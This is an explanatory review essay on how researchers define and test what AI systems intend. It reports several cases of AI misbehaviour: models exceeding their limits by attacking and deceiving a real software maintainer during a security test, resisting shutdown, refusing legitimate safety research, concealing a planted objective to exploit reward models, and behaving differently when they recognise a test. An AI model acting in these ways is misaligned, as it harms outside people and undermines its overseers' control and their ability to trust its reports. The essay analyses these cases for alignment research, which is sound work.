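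A's model must also distinguish H's wishes from things that usually accompany them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one person and stop. Whoever diverts it intends the collision but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but intends the death if one variable covers both. Similarly, if A has a single variable for what H wants and what H says, we can't use the definition to determine which of the two A is trying to satisfy. They may differ when H misspeaks, and A's model doesn't specify what A would do then.

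This makes Carlsmith's requirement of "something like a hypothesis" about H's wishes more exact and more demanding. Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide some evidence that language models have beliefs in a useful sense. They report in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that attributing beliefs to highly capable models helps predict their outputs, and that this predictability broadly increases with capability. But a system could have predictable beliefs without distinguishing H's wishes from H's praise as the definition requires.

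### How it does on the five tests

The definition does well on the five test cases from the philosophy of action, provided that the agent's model is known.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Pass | The mouse that always slips is trying to get the cheese if it thinks it might not slip |
| False belief | Pass | The calculation uses A's beliefs about H, even if they are wrong |
| Absent goal | Pass | The mouse in the empty maze is trying to find cheese if it thinks there might be some |
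| Deviant cause | Depends on the model | The excited mouse doesn't intend to slide if sliding isn't one of its choices |
| Means and ends | Partial pass | The paperclip-maker intends both good accounts and paperclips, and only its utility function shows which is the end |

The first and third results use the extension from causing to trying. Settings also help with Bratman's video-game player, who never has to intend to hit both targets. He intends to hit target 1 in settings where only the missile aimed at it is on course, and target 2 in settings where only the other missile is.

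The fourth result is less impressive than it looks. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Davidson's climber had no alternative by the time he let go, so he didn't intend to. That is plausible, but the person building the model has to decide whether the climber had a choice, which is much of what a theory of action should explain.

The fifth test shows a more serious problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades at 10 and the job they lead to at 10. Studying costs 1, so its net value is 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. Guaranteeing the grades is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, so under the definition the student doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the student's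 sense of accomplishment, which separates the value of good grades from their role in getting a job.

Ward and colleagues keep the rule that no smaller set may work, so their definition has the same problem. Suppose a bookkeeper cares about both H's accounts and the wage that good accounts bring. With the student's numbers, the bookkeeper would not intend to earn the wage under their definition. H would then miss a motive that could matter a great deal if someone else offered to pay more.

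The choice of alternatives can also change the answer. Suppose A can buy apples at two equally good shops, and the only alternative to going to the first is going to the second. The alternative is already as good without guaranteeing any outcome, so under the definition A intends nothing by going to the first shop. Comparing the trip with staying at home gives the right answer, but nobody has a general rule for choosing the comparison. The definition also takes A's utility function as given, and utility functions are very hard to infer from behaviour.

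### Reading intentions from behaviour

Since it is hard to examine an AI system's model of the world, Ward and colleagues offer a second definition based on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome that the system's policy would have caused and checks whether the policy changes. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have changed it, the system intended the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree for a system that acts optimally under every such guarantee and departs from the alternative policy only to gain utility.

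The mouse with crossed nostrils, which wants cheese but always runs away from it by mistake, shows why optimality matters. On the first definition, the mouse is trying to get cheese, because it expects to get it. But its policy causes it to get none. If the experimenter guaranteed that it would get no cheese and the mouse learned this, it would presumably stop running. On the behavioural definition, the mouse would then have intended to miss the cheese.

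Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, which suggests that it had intended to get the coin. The experiments didn't cover every combination of outcomes, so for the first agent the result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason.

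Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding sentences to its prompts. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

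In another test, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting, which shows that it wasn't just reacting to the name of any fruit. When the instructions said that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", which it described in its written reasoning as a necessary step.

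The last test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that it recognised this from the start but gave more weight to avoiding harm once it saw the name.

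The added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and gave GPT-4 information. An experimenter could separate these effects by naming C-4 without saying that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the guarantee wouldn't explain the change. Any test that guarantees an outcome by telling a language model about it needs this kind of control.

### What a court would ask

Lawyers have reason to want a definition of intention for algorithms, because some offences depend on intent. *Spoofing*, for example, is misleading other traders on a financial market by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that such an offence is hard to prosecute if nobody can say whether a trading algorithm has intentions. Courts can sometimes consider the programmer's intentions instead. In a 2020 dispute over cryptocurrency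 trades at about 250 times the going rate, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer had in mind when writing the software. That approach is harder to apply to a system that learned its own strategy.

Criminal law also treats side effects more strictly than the causal definitions do. *Direct intent* covers what someone aims at, including the means. *Oblique intent* covers side effects they know are virtually certain, and in England it can be enough for murder. The standard example is a man who blows up his own plane for the insurance money, knowing the passengers will die. If their deaths were guaranteed anyway, he would still need to destroy the plane to get paid, so under a causal definition he doesn't intend to kill them.

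In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) also counts a side effect as intended if its probability is above some threshold, given either the action alone or the action and its intended result. The second condition is needed for cases such as a bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, where the passengers will probably survive but are certain to die if the owner's plan succeeds.

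This addition would be useful for intent alignment because it distinguishes the cleaner who knows about the varnish, and so obliquely intends to ruin it, from Christiano's cleaner, who doesn't know. H could require that A not intend, directly or obliquely, anything H objects to. But this might be too strict for an assistant that has to tell H an unwelcome truth and knows that H will be upset.

Ashton's definition of direct intent has trouble separating it from oblique intent. It counts an outcome as an aim if the agent desires it, or if the agent could have done something less likely to cause it. The plane's owner could have left the bomb at home, so he directly intends the deaths under the second condition, which makes oblique intent redundant.

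Other proposals rely more on the system's design or general behaviour. *Operational Agency* (2026) compares an AI system's goal-directedness to a company's policy, and would treat a reward function designed to get around copyright protections as direct evidence of an intent to infringe. Such a reward function may be better evidence of the designers' intent than of the trained system's. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, so it could apply to systems that learn which actions lead to reward without predicting the actions' effects. The paper acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word for what such a system has learned.

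*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test for deciding how much oversight an AI system needs. Evaluators would score the system's behaviour from 0 to 4 on each of five criteria: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time and coherence. The average score would place the system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. In a hypothetical example, a system that drafts and revises contracts scores about 3.0, the second-highest level, so its users might require a lawyer to approve important clauses. Chiappetta and Mahari haven't yet validated the test, and they warn that systems might behave differently when evaluated.

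Averaging also hides differences that could matter for oversight. A system with scores of 4, 4, 0, 4 and 3 averages 3.0 even though it never acts without a prompt. More importantly for H, the test measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions, but doesn't identify those intentions. A contract drafter that worked patiently and coherently for the other side could get the same score as one that worked for H.

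## How do researchers test what a trained system is trying to do?

Researchers usually start with two aims that would each explain a system's behaviour so far, then change the situation so that the aims would lead to different actions. H could test the paperclip-maker this way by stopping its wages. The results can be hard to interpret, because a system may also change its behaviour when it is confused, when one of its skills fails or when it guesses that someone is testing it.

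### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco and colleagues, describes the CoinRun agent that kept running to the end of the level after researchers moved the coin. The agent still jumped over gaps and dodged monsters on the way. When about 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent missed the coin much less often.

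Other games gave similar results. Agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. In another game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. They trained on levels where keys were scarce. When they were then put on levels with plenty of keys, they collected more than they could use. They seemed to have come to want keys for their own sake.

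Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. They contrast it with the more familiar failure in which an agent loses its abilities and, for example, falls into the first gap.

An agent that falls into a gap and one that runs past the coin both get no reward, so we can't tell the two failures apart by their reward. Whether the second agent kept its skills depends on what the skills are for. It played well if it was trying to reach the end of the level, but badly if it was trying to get the coin. So "wrong goal" and "lost skill" are different diagnoses only if the agent has a goal apart from the one its trainers rewarded.

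Langosco and colleagues drew on "Agents and Devices" to define goal misgeneralisation. A system's goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in a new situation but its behaviour is still better predicted by assuming it pursues some goal than by a mechanical rule. The diagnosis therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer compares. In CoinRun, where levels always end on the right, the short rule "run right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same behaviour as the goal of reaching the end of the level. Moving the coin therefore gives only weak evidence about what the agent was pursuing instead of the coin.

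### Measuring ability first

The CoinRun agent's abilities were easy to see because it used them to reach the wrong place. But when a system just does a task badly, an observer can't tell whether it lacked ability or effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) have come closest to measuring the two separately, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*.

They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

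GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the system did as well as its abilities allowed, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative score means it did worse than chance. A score above 1 means the experimenter has underestimated its abilities.

In the simplest task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically out by 0.8 cm and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm, so a model that is trying to build the tallest tower should measure repeatedly.

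With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose that two models both build towers averaging 16.5 cm. The first measures so well when it has nothing else to do that it could have averaged 17.3 cm, while the second could not have beaten 16.5 cm. Their scores are

first model: (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15) ≈ 0.65

second model: (16.5 − 15) / (16.5 − 15) = 1.

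An ordinary benchmark would rank these two models equal, but on this measure the second is trying harder.

Everitt and colleagues first give a model the parts of the task separately to find out what it could have done. For the tower, they ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average result over 10,000 simulations is the performance they would expect if the model fully used its measuring ability.

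Other tasks required different abilities. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, so it had to think of possible arrangements, compare them and choose the best. In another, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five was replaced by a random one and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A final task combined all of these abilities with measuring.

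Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once before proceeding, although its output included a remark that it should probably take more measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score.

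The scores also differed from ordinary performance. No model planned and built towers perfectly, but the two leading models scored very highly for goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to choose the arrangement, so their scores were lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked in a similar order when the experimenters made a tower fall to see whether a model would rebuild it.

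Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability should have allowed.

### What the effort score can miss

Unlike MEG, this method can distinguish the mouse that hates cheese from the mouse that loves it but has crossed nostrils. If reaching the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, an experimenter can first test whether each mouse can point to the cheese. The mouse that hates cheese points correctly, so it could have earned 1, and its score is (−1 − 0) / (1 − 0) = −1. The other mouse always points the wrong way. A simulation based on its errors predicts that it will always miss, so its score is (−1 − 0) / (−1 − 0) = 1, which means it is trying as hard as it can.

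However, the method assumes that the system shows its full abilities in the preliminary test. A saboteur that also hid its abilities there would look like a willing but incompetent helper. The same problem can arise without deception, because a model that makes little effort in every task will seem less able than it is. Everitt and colleagues therefore have to assume that short, simple tasks demand less motivation than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this assumption, and they found that the longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop.

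Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measuring ability separately could in theory handle their examples of a stone that craves cheese and a mouse beside a black hole. In both cases, though, random behaviour does as well as any other, so the formula gives 0/0. The same is true of a mouse searching an empty maze. An undefined result is better than MEG's misleading score of 0, but the experimenter still has no way to detect the attempt.

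A low score also doesn't show that a model has no strong aims, because Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in their instructions. They point out that developers may have trained models to finish quickly or keep their answers short, which could conflict with measuring a block sixteen times. A high score doesn't show why a model is trying. The paperclip-maker would score 1 for keeping H's accounts as long as its wages continued.

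The 2026 maze experiments by Arghal and colleagues show how an experimenter might detect such a competing aim. The researchers gave their model the whole map because even leading language models explore partly hidden grids badly, and this weakness would have been hard to distinguish from a failure to pursue the goal. In one version, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts and reached the goal in 71.4%. On identical grids without the key, it reached the goal in 75.5% of attempts and often took a different path.

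This fits the suspicion that the key attracted the model. But the model chose its moves partly at random, so two attempts at the same grid without a key would also have differed somewhat. Comparing two such attempts would show how much of the difference was due to the key.

### A model with a planted objective

In all these experiments, nobody knew for certain what the system was trying to do, so nobody could check the conclusion. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by giving a model an objective and asking other researchers to find it.

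The objective concerned *reward models*, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws that these programs might have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a Claude model on documents describing the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They also trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

The model also exploited the other five flaws, which it had only read about. This matters for whether "objective" is the right word, because a model that had simply learned 47 habits would have had no reason to exploit these five. An aim of scoring well with reward models, whatever they reward, explains all 52. The two explanations differ in the same way as B, which wants oranges, and A, which buys whatever it thinks H wants.

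Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that found it could examine the model's training data and internal workings, including with tools that identify concepts in its activations. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This suggests that questioning a system may not reveal its aims, though four teams and one model are too few to show how often each method works.

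The exercise tests the investigators' methods more than AI systems. An investigator who can find a planted objective may still miss one that developed by accident, especially if it is vaguer or conflicts with others. The teams also knew that there was a hidden objective to find. H might have to investigate a bookkeeper that has none, and an investigator who always reports one wouldn't help H find that out.

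### Resisting shutdown or following instructions?

People tend to suspect a bad motive when an AI system does something alarming. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some language models had interfered with an attempt to shut them down while they were working on simple tasks. The interference seemed to come from a drive for self-preservation.

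Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, re-examined the behaviour in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They noticed that the models had been instructed both to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but not told which took priority. A model might have interfered with the shutdown because it inferred that its user cared more about the tasks. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting.

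This is strong evidence against a drive for self-preservation that overrides clear instructions. We would also expect it from a system that was trying to do what its user wanted but had misunderstood. But it doesn't exclude a weaker wish to keep running, or to finish a task, that gives way when the user is firm. Researchers could look for a wish to keep running by waiting until a model has no tasks left and then telling it to shut down. Any resistance then couldn't be a misguided attempt to finish the work.

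The same kind of explanation has appeared in other cases. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes evaluations in which Claude 4.5 models tended to refuse to help with some safety research, such as work on reducing self-preservation in AI systems. The refusals suggested a worrying motive, but when Anthropic investigated similar cases in a later model, it found that the model may have interpreted the request as an attempt to trick it into misbehaving.

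### An incident replayed with different facts

A harder case arose in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI systems, was testing the security skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests are deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it attacked a software project unrelated to the test and tried to deceive its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

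The model's written reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated character. If the model sincerely believed that, it made an honest mistake like the apple-buyer's, but the false belief is no excuse if it would have attacked anyway. Replaying the incident with different facts can help decide between these explanations, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

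A model working on a long task periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the outside world, or asked it about the maintainer.

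After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. If the false belief had caused the attacks, they should have become rarer as these answers changed. But even with all 16 edits, the model continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had a much larger effect than the 16 edits.

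Anthropic's replays also suggest that the model was easier to stop before an attack than during one. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the model started the attack in 83% of runs, but in only 13% when a warning about harm to real people was inserted beforehand. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2% of runs, or 5% with explicit evidence that the people were real. Anthropic calls this "momentum", because the model seemed to become convinced by its own progress notes that its approach was legitimate. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that three other models started the attack in between 0% and 13% of runs at a comparable point.

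So the model knew that it would harm somebody, at least when asked. It might have cared too little about this, or it might not have considered it while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models reasoned explicitly about harm in between 11% and 57% of the runs in which they attacked. The results also depend on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause real harm, but only three showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

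### Beliefs that suit the task

Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching the conclusions that allowed it to carry on. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every bad argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one, the model noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

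That one-sidedness hints at motivated reasoning, but it has another possible explanation. Models spend much of their training in artificial environments and might be too ready to conclude that they are in one, whether or not this helps them. An experimenter could test this by changing the rules so that the model may act only on a real system, and concluding that the system is simulated would end the task. If the model then tended to argue badly that the system was real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger.

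Anthropic tried a different comparison in an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security exercises. It took individual pieces of evidence from one incident and showed them to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. But only the original had instructions stating that it had no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. Some of the difference may therefore have been reasonable.

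Anthropic first said that the models in these incidents attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Mythos 5 was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer, which is another reason not to take its statements at face value.

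In the same assessment, a mistaken belief better explains what Claude Opus 4.7 did. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. It was reckless not to check, but its behaviour depended on what it thought it was allowed to do.

Motivated reasoning is a difficulty for Christiano's definition, which excuses mistakes about what H wants. Suppose the apple shop is nearer, and this leads the apple-buyer to decide that H likes apples. It believes it is trying to do what H wants, but H would hardly call this an honest mistake. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention has the same difficulty, because it takes an agent's beliefs as given, however the agent formed them. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 pursued no goals of its own in the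 AISI incident and stayed focused on its assigned task throughout. Even if that is right, a system can stay focused on the task H set without trying to do what H wants.

### Why a low rate can mislead

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises to test whether other models would behave the same way. The table shows how often each model attempted the last stage of an attack on an outsider and, when it did not complete an attack, the main kind of reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

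| Model | Attempted the last stage | Main reason for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
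| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither of the last two models attacked, but GPT-5.5 seems to have held back mainly because it couldn't see how to succeed. If so, it might attack when the obstacles are smaller or it is more capable. A test that only counted attacks would miss this difference. But these explanations come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect why they acted as they did, and the researchers describe the classification as only indicative.

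A model may also behave well because it knows it is being watched. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, while the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models have better motives or are just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful if it had thought the results it was getting were real. It stated in 89% of runs that they were fabricated.

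### Learning from a chimpanzee

Psychologists faced these problems in the 1960s and 1970s, when several teams taught sign language to apes and some reported remarkable conversations. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and found that many of Nim's signs copied or responded to his teachers' prompts.

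In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at AISI, argue that research on "scheming" AI systems was repeating the mistakes of researchers who tried to teach apes language. They say too much of it relied on striking anecdotes. Researchers often lacked a clear hypothesis or a control condition that could have shown them to be wrong, and they used words such as "wants" and "pretends" to describe what models did without establishing that the words applied. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming by AI systems, but they want claims about a system's mind to face the same tests as other scientific claims.

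Langosco and colleagues meet these standards well. They changed where the coin appeared in training, showed that the behaviour changed with it, and said what they meant by a goal. Everitt and colleagues also meet them, since they define their measure, compare it with random behaviour and check whether longer texts explain the result. Their description of the models as motivated goes beyond the evidence only if a reader takes it to mean that the models have feelings about the blocks. The hidden-objective audit has the best control, because the right answer was known, but it involved only one model.

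Rajamanoharan and Nanda do almost exactly what Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They took an alarming behaviour, proposed a more mundane explanation, and changed the one factor that would distinguish it from the alarming one. Anthropic's first account of its own incidents fell short of this standard because it inferred beliefs from what the models wrote, but its later experiments are a considerable improvement.

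AISI's replay meets most of the standards. Järviniemi and colleagues stated the hypothesis that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, varied the evidence, compared several models and reported how often each behaviour occurred. Their conclusion that the model often attacks when it can recognise the harm is well supported, at least for simulated security exercises. Their further claim of motivated reasoning is less secure because they didn't test a case where the convenient conclusion is that the target is real. They acknowledge that their evidence about its causes is indirect, partly because they don't know enough about how Anthropic trained the model.

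## Can alignment be defined without mentioning motivation?

Vanessa Kosoy would rather define alignment by what a system achieves than by what it is trying to do. She finds intent alignment ill-defined, and she argued in the discussion of Christiano's post that, where it is well defined, it is too weak to deal with the urgent part of the problem. She and other researchers have proposed definitions that replace A's motives with something easier to state mathematically.

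### When does a mistake about H stop being about H?

Kosoy tested the idea of intent alignment on inverse reinforcement learning, where a system must assume something about how H's choices reflect H's wishes before it can infer H's reward function. If those assumptions are badly wrong, the system may infer a reward that has nothing to do with H. Kosoy asked whether such a system is still intent-aligned, since it is trying to do what H wants but is wrong about what that is. If it isn't, she asked what distinguishes being wrong about H's wishes from optimising something unrelated.

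Three versions of A show why the line is hard to draw:

- A assumes that H buys what H likes best. H buys apples because the shop has no oranges, so A starts buying apples.
- A assumes that people spend the most time on what they enjoy. H spends hours on the phone to the bank, so A arranges more calls to the bank.
- A assumes that H always chooses the worst option. H buys oranges every week, so A stops H from getting any.

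The first A is Christiano's apple-buyer, and the third behaves like an enemy. But all three infer a reward and maximise it, and a programmer could label the inferred reward "what H wants" in each case. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment depends on both the algorithm and how we interpret it.

She also imagined an agent whose internal language contains a symbol for the "true reward", defined as whatever the user truly wants. If the agent maximises the expected true reward, one can call it intent-aligned and call everything it does wrong an innocent mistake. But Kosoy says such an agent could be anything unless its designers build assumptions about the true reward into its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with. For example, it might start out certain that the user truly wants paperclips.

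Shah replied that the answer depends on the details, but that the system Kosoy described isn't intent-aligned. He admitted that the boundary is fuzzy, and thought it was clearer that the system isn't corrigible. He also thought that someone with all the relevant information could usually tell whether a system is intent-aligned. He accepted that this judgement requires interpretation, but said it can still be good evidence about whether a system is safe.

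Shah's reply judges the case without giving a general rule, though his remark about corrigibility suggests that a system's mistakes could count as mistakes about H for as long as H can correct them. If H complains about the calls to the bank, the second A might revise its estimate and stop, while the third A might take every complaint as encouragement. Someone would still have to define what counts as a correction, and an A that misunderstands H's choices may misunderstand H's complaints too.

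Kosoy considers intent alignment too weak because a well-meaning system could still cause a disaster. In her main example, an AI called Alpha serves a user, and a malicious superintelligence called Beta gives Alpha reason to believe that it is in a simulation run by Beta. Alpha takes an irreversible action because the simulated user would approve of it, but Alpha is in the real world, and the result is catastrophic. Shah said that if Alpha could predict that the real user would object, it would be hard to call Alpha intent-aligned. Kosoy answered that Alpha might not predict this, because it has the simulated user in mind.

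Shah accepted that flawed reasoning of this kind could be disastrous, but he saw no argument that it is more likely than a system pursuing the wrong goal. He compared choosing what to research to choosing between two machines for determining whether 21 coin tosses gave more heads than tails. One is easy to build but misreports each toss 1% of the time. The other makes no mistakes, but there is only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. The first gives the right answer about 97% of the time, compared with 75% for the second, with a guess if it isn't ready. Shah meant this only to illustrate why an imperfect but achievable condition can be worth pursuing.

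### A game with one shared payoff

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model alignment as a game, now often called an assistance game, in which H and A receive the same payoff. They wanted to avoid a robot that watches people make coffee every morning and comes to want coffee itself. Instead, the robot's fixed objective should be to get H whatever H wants, which is close to Christiano's de dicto reading.

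The game has seven ingredients:

- a set of states *s* that the world can be in;
- a set of actions for H and a set of actions for A;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible parameters θ, each describing something H might want;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), whose value both players receive;
- a prior probability for each combination of starting state and θ;
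- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight.

H learns θ at the start and A does not, though both know the prior. At each step they see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The best pair of policies is the pair with the highest value of

E[Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_H, a_A; θ)].

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, H wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and A initially thinks every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. H goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that A's best choice is the one that would be best if θ equalled its average under A's beliefs.

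Suppose θ is 0.49, so a staple is worth slightly more than a paperclip. A expects H to make whatever brings the most reward immediately, and to make one of each only if the two are worth the same.

| H makes | Reward now | A concludes | A makes | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, and 0.25 on average | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

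H gives up 0.02 now by making one of each, and gains 4.1 later. H should do this whenever 1 + 50 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. H teaches and A learns because this raises their shared payoff, not because anyone told them to.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. A demonstrator who collected as much reward as possible went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. One who also visited other good spots taught the robot more, and the robot then earned more reward.

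The definition doesn't need the word "trying" once A receives R as its payoff. The mathematics then concerns which policy would maximise that payoff, not whether A wants to maximise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify this by contrasting AI systems with employees, who have desires of their own. They hold that AI misalignment arises entirely because the machine doesn't know the right reward function, since if designers could write that function down, they could program it in.

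The most important assumption in an assistance game is that the system's payoff is the human's reward. The CoinRun agent makes this assumption look doubtful, because it ran past the coin its trainers had rewarded it for getting. An assistance game describes how a system would behave if it had that payoff, but doesn't provide a way to find out whether a trained system has it.

The two players also need to understand each other. The best pair of policies is the one they would choose if they could agree on both policies before H learned θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that programming a person to follow an agreed policy is clearly infeasible. Suppose θ is 0.9 and H makes two staples to show A what *not* to make. A concludes that H prefers staples and makes 90 of them, which are worth 9, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81. This is the kind of mistake that Kosoy described.

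Shah suggested that intent alignment generalises the assistance game. In the game, designers build the machine to assign probabilities to what H might want. A system trying to help H should form such beliefs anyway, because they are useful for helping, and should gather information to improve them. Shah hoped that designers could get this behaviour without the game's more artificial assumptions, such as a fixed reward function for H. On his view, an assistance game is a formal model of one aligned agent in a toy setting. Intent alignment in general would still need a definition of trying.

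### Proving that a system does well enough

Kosoy starts instead from precise requirements that would make a system safe, then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes (2021) contrasts this with the more common approach of starting with a likely kind of AI and working out how to make it safe. Kosoy usually proves a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse a learning algorithm does than the best policy, given a set of assumptions about the world.

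In the version Kosoy favours, the algorithm doesn't know which hypothesis about the world is true. Its regret is an average over the hypotheses *h* in its prior:

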